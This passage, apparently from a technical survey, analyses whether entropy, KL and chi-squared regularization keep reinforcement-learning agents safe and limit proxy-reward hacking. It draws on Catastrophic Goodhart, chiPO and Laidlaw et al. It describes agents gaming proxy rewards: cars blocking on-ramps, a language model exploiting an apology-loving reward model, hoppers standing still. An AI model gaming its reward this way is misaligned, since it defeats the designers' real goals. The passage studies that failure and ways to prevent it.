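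The penalty for failure has to grow with the temperature, because at high temperatures the entropy bonus outweighs any fixed penalty and the policy becomes nearly uniform. The penalty also has to be larger when failure comes long after the mistake that made it unavoidable. With a discount factor of 0.95, a penalty 20 steps away is discounted to 36% of its value.

The theorem covers safety without added noise. For robustness to noise, Massiani and colleagues rely on their pendulum and hopping-robot experiments, which used 25 training seeds for each temperature. The following table shows how often the agents avoided failure when noise disturbed their most likely actions:

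| Temperature α | Pendulum, noise up to 1 | Pendulum, noise up to 2 | Hopper, no noise | Hopper, noise up to 0.5 | Hopper, noise up to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 16% | 0% | 93% | 31% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 42% | 100% | 54% | 14% |
| 0.8 | 100% | 63% | 100% | 92% | 42% |
| 1.0 | 100% | 61% | 89% | 83% | 48% |

The noise was large relative to the controls, which ranged from −2 to 2 for the pendulum and from −1 to 1 for the hopper. Higher temperatures helped considerably, but the benefit had a limit. Without noise, the hopper failed more often at α = 1 than at 0.5 or 0.8, perhaps because some training runs went badly or the penalty was too small for that temperature. The paper gives the hopper's penalty as 500 in the text but 300 in the list of settings.

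The pendulum earned more reward by leaning toward a target angle of 40 degrees, but agents with higher temperatures stayed closer to upright. At high temperatures, some hoppers learned to stand still and collect the reward for not falling. These agents are very robust by the measure in the table, but they no longer do the task.

Episodes in these two experiments ended at failure, so the bonus for staying alive may have contributed to the result. Massiani and colleagues point out that losing future entropy is an additional penalty for failing. With continuous actions, this is true only while entropy is positive, because a policy precise enough to have negative entropy would gain by failing. In their grid task, the agent kept collecting entropy after falling off the cliff, so its detour doesn't depend on the bonus for staying alive.

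### When each effect dominates

The same incentive leads the vehicle to leave its track and the agent to avoid a cliff. Suppose only a fraction f of the actions in a narrow state are acceptable, while all actions in an open state are equally good. Choosing the narrow state reduces the entropy term by about α log(1/f), so the agent prefers it only if the narrow state's long-run reward is higher by more than that amount.

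In the small example from Zhang and colleagues, the good state is the narrow one, and its reward advantage of 2 is less than the 2.30 of entropy the agent loses by choosing it. Raising the penalty for the bad state from 1 to 1.31 would make the agent prefer the good state, which is consistent with the condition that Massiani and colleagues place on the penalty. In a harder task, the penalty has to make up for the entropy lost over every precise step, so a long maneuver with many motors needs a much larger one.

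The entropy bonus should help when an open route also achieves the goal, since the agent then gives up little reward to stay away from danger. It should hurt when the only good route is narrow and the penalty for failure is small. If failure ends the episode, a positive bonus adds to the penalty for failing, but if success ends it, the bonus discourages the agent from finishing.

Taking the most likely action after training fixes only some of these problems. It stops an agent from eventually choosing a harmful action by chance, and the safety result for failure penalties depends on it. In the small example at α = 1, however, the most likely first action leads to the bad state, so always taking the most likely action would raise the share of episodes that end there from 57% under the softmax policy to 100%.

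## Whether the guarantee covers a proxy reward

Designers often train an agent on a proxy reward because they can't measure what they want. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) describes a traffic simulator where the true goal is short commutes and the proxy is average speed. Self-driving cars trained on the proxy blocked the on-ramps, which let highway traffic flow freely while drivers on the ramps waited indefinitely. This is reward hacking, in which the agent gets more proxy reward while its true return falls below that of the policy it started from.

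The reward theorem seems to address this problem. Let the proxy U take the place of the trained reward and the true reward R take the place of the altered one. For a single decision, the change-of-measure bound becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[R]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_\pi[U]-\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_0)-\alpha\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\bigl[e^{(U-R)/\alpha}\bigr].$$

A designer can measure the first two terms on the right during training. The last term, the error term, depends on how much the proxy overrates actions and how often the reference policy takes them. Suppose the proxy overrates one action by 3, is right about all the others, and the reference policy takes that action 1% of the time. The error term is then 0.17 at α = 1 and 2.08 at α = 0.2. The inequality holds for any positive α, so a designer can evaluate it at a value other than the training temperature if that gives a better guarantee.

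### Errors that are small everywhere

If the proxy reward is never off by more than δ, every policy's true return differs from its proxy return by at most δ per step. In the worst case, the true reward is δ below the proxy everywhere, so the policy with the highest proxy return also has the highest worst-case return. An entropy bonus does not improve this worst case.

For example, suppose the proxy rewards for the bandit's two arms are 2 and 1, with δ = 0.1. The greedy policy earns at least 1.9, while the softmax policy at α = 1 earns at least 1.631. The change-of-measure bound for the softmax policy is only 1.520, because it also subtracts the KL penalty.

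The same reasoning applies to a proxy that never overrates anything, however much it underrates. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) tests this idea on language models. It reports that a KL penalty greatly improved policies trained on an ordinary reward model, but was unnecessary after the researchers fine-tuned the reward model to be pessimistic.

Laidlaw and colleagues object that a uniform limit on the error is unrealistic. In many real cases of reward hacking, the proxy is accurate for ordinary behaviour and wrong by an arbitrarily large amount in some unusual states.

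### Errors spread over many actions

Now suppose the errors average zero under the reference policy and have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The error term is then at most σ²/(2α), so the proxy overstates the policy's return by at most α KL + σ²/(2α). Choosing the α that makes this smallest gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[U]-\mathbb{E}_\pi[R]\;\le\;\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_0)}.$$

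A near-deterministic choice among a million actions has a KL divergence of about 13.8 nats from the uniform policy, so the loss is at most 5.3σ. This bound is nearly tight, because an agent that always chose the most overrated action would lose about 4.9σ on average, the expected maximum of a million independent normal errors.

A more random policy has a lower KL divergence from the reference policy, which limits how much it can exploit errors in the proxy. At 1 nat, the loss is at most 1.4σ. Entropy therefore offers protection, but the designer also wants to know whether the true return rises. Suppose the true reward and the error are independent and normal under the reference policy, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. At 2 nats, the softmax policy has a proxy return of 2.83 and a true return of 1.41, and the bound guarantees a true return of at least 0.83. At 8 nats, all three figures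 double. In this example, stronger optimization widens the gap between the proxy and true returns, but it also raises both the true return and the guaranteed minimum.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive the same square-root formula from the same inequality. They apply it to the true reward instead of the error, so σ√(2 KL) bounds how much true reward any policy can gain over the reference policy.

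### One exploit among a thousand actions

A concentrated error is much more dangerous. Suppose there are 1,000 actions, of which 500 have a true reward of 1 and 500 have a true reward of 0. The proxy is right about 999 of them but rates one of the worthless actions 10. At α = 0.2 with a uniform reference, the softmax policy almost always picks that action, choosing any other less than once in 10¹⁶ decisions.

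The policy's proxy return is 10. The KL penalty subtracts 1.38 and the error term subtracts 8.62, so the guaranteed return is 0, to within rounding. The true return is also 0, so the bound is accurate here, but it guarantees the designer nothing of value. A uniform policy would have earned 0.5.

As with the largest cut in the zero-budget set, the KL penalty offsets only α log(1/π₀(a)) of the error, here 1.38 out of 10. Offsetting the whole error would require an action with a reference probability of about 2 × 10⁻²². A type of text is usually more probable than that under a language model, although a particular long text can be that improbable. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. The language model kept exploiting this until training collapsed.

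Raising the temperature isn't a good remedy. α must exceed 1.36 before the agent takes the exploit less than half the time, and at that temperature the agent is only about twice as likely to choose a given good action as a given worthless one. The KL penalty also affects an exploit and a real discovery in the same way, so a rare action truly worth 10 would be just as attractive as the exploit. *GARDO* (2025), which studies image generators, notes that between two outputs equally likely under the reference policy, the trained policy favours the one with the higher proxy reward, even if its true reward is lower.

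Proxy errors can also do harm when the misrated action isn't the one the agent most prefers. According to *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), if the proxy rates a bad output above the policy's current average but below the best output, training can stall near the bad output. The change-of-measure bound still holds for the stalled policy, but it doesn't cover how long the stall lasts.

### Heavy-tailed errors

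A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding a large value x eventually shrinks more slowly than e^(−tx) for every positive t. If U−R is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, the average of e^((U−R)/α) under that policy is infinite at every temperature α, so the bound gives no guarantee.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this is a weakness of KL divergence itself, not just of the bound. Their Theorem 1 states that for any heavy-tailed distribution, there is another distribution with an arbitrarily high mean and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the first.

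The proof works by raising the probability of exceeding a high threshold t to c/t, for some constant c. Values above t then add at least about c to the average. The KL divergence is at most about (c/t) log(1/q), where q is the original probability of exceeding t. For a heavy-tailed distribution, log(1/q) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence goes to zero as t increases.

Suppose the chance of an error above x is x⁻³ for x ≥ 1, and let c = 10. With a threshold of 1,000, the new policy makes errors above the threshold in 1% of decisions instead of one in a billion. This raises the average error by 15, at a KL divergence of 0.15 nats. With a threshold of a million, the average rises by the same amount, but the divergence is only 0.0003 nats. If the errors were normally distributed with the same standard deviation, raising the average by 15 would require a divergence of at least 150 nats.

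Theorem 2 shows the opposite for light tails. A limit on KL divergence also limits the average, which approaches its original value as the divergence goes to zero. Theorem 3 extends the heavy-tailed result to language models, where each action adds a token and the reward depends only on the finished text. So if the proxy has heavy tails but the true reward doesn't, some policies have an enormous proxy return and almost no KL divergence from the reference policy, but a true return no better than the reference policy's.

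These are existence results. With a fixed temperature and heavy tails, the KL-regularized objective has no maximum, so the outcome depends on the training process. Kwa and colleagues think both the proxy return and the KL divergence would probably grow without limit, which could still improve the true return. They consider failure more likely when the designer caps the divergence, as some implementations do by adjusting the penalty during training. Under a cap, an agent can raise its proxy return by making its rare exploits more extreme.

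They suggest using a bounded or light-tailed proxy where possible, but note that bounding can itself distort the goal. For example, a stock-trading agent with clipped rewards would have no incentive to distinguish huge gains or losses from those at the clipping limit. Clipping the proxy also doesn't help if the true reward has a heavy lower tail. If some actions can do unlimited harm, even a bounded proxy overrates them by an unlimited amount.

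### Why light tails are not enough

When the error is light-tailed and independent of the true reward, Kwa and colleagues' Theorem 4 gives an encouraging result. As the temperature falls toward zero, the true return grows without limit, provided that the true reward has no upper limit. The last step of the printed proof assumes the limit it is meant to establish, but there is a short way to repair it. Because U is the sum of R and the error, exp(U/α) is the product of exp(R/α) and a factor for the error. Under independence, the softmax policy therefore has the same distribution of true rewards as if it had trained on R itself. (This requires tails light enough for an optimal policy to exist at every temperature.)

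Independence is a strong assumption, but weaker assumptions that sound sufficient can fail. Kwa and colleagues give an example where the true reward is normal with standard deviation 1. The error is normal with standard deviation 2 when the true reward lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. The proxy is right on average at every level of true reward, and its errors are light-tailed. However, outputs with a very high proxy reward almost all come from the middle range, where errors are large. Kwa and colleagues give 0 as the limit of the true return under strong selection. The correct limit seems to be 1, because within that range, a higher true reward means a smaller error is enough to reach the same proxy reward. In either case, the true return stops improving while the proxy return keeps rising.

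The paper's other two theorems replace the KL penalty with selection, keeping only outputs whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold. With independent errors, as the threshold rises, the true return falls back to the reference policy's average if the tails are sufficiently heavy and grows without limit if they are sufficiently light. The shape of the tail therefore matters for selection as well as for the KL penalty.

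### Measured tails

To find out which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 shorter texts written by the language model Llama 7B-chat. The rewards looked approximately normal for Pythia on random tokens and for Starling on Llama's texts. The evidence for Starling on random tokens was ambiguous.

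They also searched for token sequences with extreme rewards, using a method for finding adversarial inputs. The best sequence had a reward of 2.24, but Llama had about an e⁻¹³⁴⁰ chance of writing it. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and a gain in reward of only 0.026. Such sequences therefore don't provide the large gains in reward at small KL divergence that the heavy-tailed theorem describes.

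These measurements are of the proxy reward, but the theorems for language models depend on its error. Kwa and colleagues argue that a light-tailed reward strongly suggests a light-tailed error, because otherwise the heavy tails of the error and the true reward would have to cancel out. The samples also can't rule out rare exploits. An exploit with a one-in-a-million probability has only a 1.6% chance of appearing among 16,000 texts, and at α = 0.2 the KL penalty offsets only 2.8 units of its error.

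Kwa and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why reinforcement learning from human feedback works as well as it does. Earlier experiments found that true quality eventually falls under strong optimization, even though the tails here seem light. They attribute the fall to dependence between error and quality, since optimizing for errors may bring out features that people dislike.

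### Replacing KL with chi-squared divergence

The χ² (chi-squared) divergence penalizes rare exploits more severely than the KL divergence does. Let w(a) = π(a)/π₀(a) be the factor by which a policy has increased an action's probability. The KL divergence is the average of log w under the policy, while 1 + χ² is the average of w. An action that becomes 1,000 times more likely contributes 6.9 times its new probability to the KL divergence and 1,000 times its new probability to 1 + χ².

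A standard inequality, Cauchy–Schwarz, turns this into a different limit on the loss:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[U-R]\;\le\;\sqrt{\bigl(1+\chi^2(\pi\|\pi_0)\bigr)\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\bigl[(U-R)^2\bigr]}.$$

This requires only a finite mean squared error under the reference policy, a condition that many heavy-tailed distributions meet. In the earlier heavy-tailed example, raising the threshold from 1,000 to 1 million lowers the KL divergence to nearly zero but raises χ² from about 100,000 to 100 million.

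For the task with one exploit, the best policy under a χ² penalty has a simple form. With a penalty of 0.2 times the average of w, the probability of each action grows linearly with its proxy reward above a cutoff, and is zero below it. The results compare as follows:

| Penalty | Coefficient | Chance of the exploit | Chance of a good action | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL | 0.2 | Almost 1 | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |
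| KL | 2.94 | 0.024 | 0.571 | 0.571 |
| χ² | 0.2 | 0.024 | 0.976 | 0.976 |

The coefficients of the two penalties aren't comparable, so the second row uses a temperature at which the KL policy takes the exploit as rarely as the χ² policy does. At that temperature, the KL policy is nearly uniform over the other actions. The χ² policy still avoids the worthless actions, because doubling the probability of half the actions has a low χ² penalty.

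For the policy in the last row, the χ² inequality also gives a better guarantee: a true return of 0.72, compared with −0.50 under the KL bound, even with the most favourable α. KL gives the better guarantee when errors are diffuse and optimization is strong. If an agent always takes one action out of a million, the χ² inequality allows a loss of 1,000σ, while the KL bound allows 5.3σ if the errors are normally distributed. A χ² penalty also suppresses a highly rated action just as much when the rating is correct. If the action rated 10 were truly worth 10, the χ² policy would still take it only 2.4% of the time.

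### A guarantee based on preference data

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, apply this idea to language models that learn from a fixed set of human comparisons. They show that when rewards range from 0 to a maximum M, training with a KL penalty with coefficient α can multiply an output's probability by up to about e^(M/α). Adding a χ² penalty reduces this limit to about 1 + M/α. With M = 1 and α = 0.1, these limits are about 22,000 and 11.

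χPO modifies direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without building a separate reward model. The theorem assumes that the reference policy generated the responses being compared, and that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of preferring one response to another depends on the difference in their rewards. It also assumes that the family of policies contains the ideal regularized policy and that the rewards implied by each policy are bounded.

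Under these assumptions, χPO does nearly as well as any policy that the data cover well. Its shortfall relative to a policy π\* shrinks in proportion to √(C/n), where n is the number of comparisons and C is the average of π\*/π₀ under π\*. But the constant in front grows as e^(2M), which is about 22,000 for M = 5. Huang and colleagues attribute this factor to the Bradley–Terry model and note that earlier results have it too.

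One of their examples shows how missing data leads to hacking. The reference policy takes a safe action, worth 0.5, half the time. It takes each of two rare actions with probability 1/(2n), and one is worth 1 and the other 0. All other actions are worth 0. With n comparisons, there is a good chance that neither rare action appears in the data, so the learner may swap their values. Suppose it does, with n = 100 and a coefficient of 0.1. The KL-regularized policy then takes the worthless rare action 60% of the time and earns 0.20. With the combined χ² and KL penalty, the policy takes that action 2.9% of the time and earns 0.47. The KL-regularized policy would earn at most 0.42 at any coefficient.

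In an experiment, they trained a model with about a billion parameters to summarize posts, and had GPT-4o compare the summaries with a baseline. The table gives average win rates over three seeds:

| Coefficient | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At the standard setting in the first row, the difference is within the margin of error, but χPO has a clear advantage with longer training or weaker regularization. Some of this advantage is expected because χPO adds a second penalty with the same coefficient, which keeps the model closer to the reference. The experiment shows that χPO is less sensitive to a badly chosen coefficient, but not that its best result beats DPO's.

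In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) generalize the approach using Rényi divergences, which include KL as a limiting case and log(1 + χ²) as the order-2 case. They prove that a penalty from this family can give finite guarantees for a class of heavy-tailed rewards where the KL argument fails. They report that higher-order penalties did better than KL in experiments with artificially heavy-tailed rewards and with attacks on the reward model's tokens.

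### When the agent can reach new states

Over many steps, the error term in the change-of-measure bound is an average over the states the trained policy visits. A proxy may be accurate in the states the reference policy visits and badly wrong elsewhere, so testing it on the reference policy's behaviour isn't enough.

Laidlaw and colleagues address this by comparing how often each policy visits each pair of a state and an action. They define a proxy as a reward whose correlation ρ with the true reward is positive over the pairs that the base policy visits. Write ΔU and ΔR for a policy's average gains per step over the base policy, and σ_U and σ_R for the standard deviations of the two rewards under the base policy. Theorem 5.1 states that

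$$\frac{\Delta R}{\sigma_R}\;\ge\;\frac1\rho\left(\frac{\Delta U}{\sigma_U}-\sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right),$$

where χ² compares the two policies' visits. The policy must not visit any pair that the base policy never visits. The proof applies Cauchy–Schwarz to the part of the proxy that the true reward doesn't explain, which has variance 1 − ρ² in standardized units.

In the task with one exploit, the proxy correlates at 0.84 with the true reward under the uniform policy, so it qualifies as a good proxy even though a KL-regularized agent hacks it completely. For the χ² policy, this theorem guarantees a true return of 0.83, compared with 0.72 from the simpler inequality.

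The theorem can't always guarantee an improvement. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that for any correlation between 0 and 1, there is a task where a policy improves both rewards but the right-hand side of the bound is never positive. In that case, maximizing the bound still avoids reward hacking, but only because it yields a policy with no guaranteed improvement over the base policy.

They also prove that penalizing differences between action probabilities can't guarantee an improvement in true return, whether the penalty uses KL, χ² or a related divergence. Their counterexample has a good state that the base policy leaves with probability 1 − γ at each step. The altered policy doubles that probability. At γ = 0.99, the chance of leaving rises from 1% to 2%, which adds only 0.004 nats of KL divergence per step in that state but cuts the agent's discounted time there by a third. Leaving raises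 the proxy reward, so the regularized objective goes up while the true return goes down.

They tested the alternatives in several environments, including a pandemic simulator where the proxy ignores the political cost of restrictions, and an insulin controller where it gives priority to saving money. The table shows the median true reward over five seeds, and higher is better:

| Regularization | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Insulin (thousands) | Language model |
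|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| Actions, KL | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| Actions, χ² | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 |
| State–action visits, KL | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | Same as actions |
| State–action visits, χ² | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | Same as actions |
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 |

Every penalty prevented the collapse that occurred without one. In the pandemic and insulin tasks, however, penalties on visits improved on the base policy, while penalties on actions brought essentially no improvement. The two kinds of penalty are equivalent for a language model that writes one response to one prompt, but they could differ for one that holds long conversations or uses tools. The results are somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose the coefficient that gave each method the highest true reward, which a designer with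 only a proxy couldn't do.

### Evidence from learned reward models

In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton trained small reward models to imitate a larger "gold" model that stood in for human judgment. As the policy's KL divergence from its starting point grew, the gold reward rose with the square root of the divergence and then fell. Later researchers call this reward over-optimization. The 2026 survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* finds the same pattern across training methods and model sizes. It adds that retraining the reward model on new feedback slows over-optimization, with smaller gains each time.

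Aouad and colleagues repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They collected 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and trained each proxy on up to 300,000 comparisons. The gain in gold reward grew roughly as the square root of whichever was smaller, the KL divergence or the logarithm of the number of comparisons. This formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation.

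Their theory accounts for the second limit. It assumes independent, normally distributed gold rewards and a reference policy that contains no information about them. A policy can then learn only about responses that appear in the comparisons, so its gain is at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)), where M is now the number of comparisons and p is the fraction of responses that suit a given prompt. With p = 1, this bound is 5.16σ for 300,000 comparisons and 5.29σ for twice as many. Aouad and colleagues therefore recommend letting the KL divergence grow only with the logarithm of the amount of data. Optimizing beyond that point risks exploiting the proxy's errors.

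The location of the proxy's errors matters as well as their size. If the true reward and the proxy are jointly normal with a positive correlation, lowering the temperature never reduces the softmax policy's true return. For the return to fall, the relationship must therefore depart from this pattern somewhere. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) derives how win rate depends on KL divergence for different patterns of error. If the proxy is inaccurate for high-reward outputs, the win rate looks acceptable at low divergence but collapses as divergence grows. Errors among poor outputs matter much less.

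A reward model's overall accuracy can hide errors on the subset of behaviour that optimization amplifies. *CriticHack* (2026), which tests reward models that score robots from images, found this in one of them.

The KL-regularized optimum doesn't fully determine the outcome of training. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) examines training in stages, where the current policy becomes the new reference after each stage. In theory, k stages at temperature α have the same optimum as one stage at α/k. The two procedures reached similar proxy rewards, but the staged version reached a significantly higher true reward. Since the optimum is the same, the researchers attribute the difference to the path training takes.

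### Whether this amounts to a safety guarantee

A safety guarantee should let a designer determine before deployment that an agent will behave acceptably. The main obstacle is that the error term contains the true reward. Liu and colleagues note that reward-robust methods assume the true reward lies in the robust set, and a theorem about the set can't establish that assumption.

The designer could try to estimate the error term by having people judge a sample of the reference policy's actions. This works badly because the exponential gives so much weight to rare errors. Suppose one action in a million is overrated by 10 and the proxy is otherwise right. A sample of 10,000 judgments has a 99% chance of missing the exploit, in which case the estimated error term is zero. At α = 0.2, the correct value is 7.24. The χ² inequality is less sensitive to rare errors. For a policy with 1 + χ² = 2.5,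 missing the same exploit changes the limit on the loss by only 0.016.

The choice of reference policy also matters. A plain entropy bonus uses the uniform policy, and there is no general reason to think that acting at random is safe. An insulin controller that picked doses uniformly at random could kill a patient. Proxy errors may also be larger for random actions, because people design proxies with sensible behaviour in mind. The measurements by Kwa and colleagues are consistent with this, since Starling's rewards looked clearly light-tailed on text from a language model but not on random tokens. There is more reason to think a KL penalty is safe when its reference is a policy that people have already observed in use, although they have observed it only in the situations that arose.

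Even a correct guarantee may allow unacceptable outcomes. If the exploit in the earlier task were truly worth −1,000 instead of 0, the bound would guarantee a return of at least −1,000, and the agent would earn almost exactly that. The guarantee also covers only the average return, so it permits rare disasters if ordinary returns are high enough to offset them.

There is still a good case for the bound as a conditional guarantee. Anyone who can justify a limit on the error term can calculate a minimum true return from two quantities that are easy to measure. The bound holds for every policy at every stage of optimization, so training need not have converged. It also doesn't require a model of how the proxy might fail or of an adversary who exploits it.

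The guarantee is most useful when errors are small and diffuse. In the earlier example with normal errors, the designer observes a proxy gain of 2.83 at a KL divergence of 2 nats. The true return is then higher than the reference policy's as long as the errors have a standard deviation below 1.41. The designer could estimate this standard deviation well by having people judge a sample of the reference policy's actions, but would still have to assume that errors too rare to appear in the sample follow the same normal distribution.
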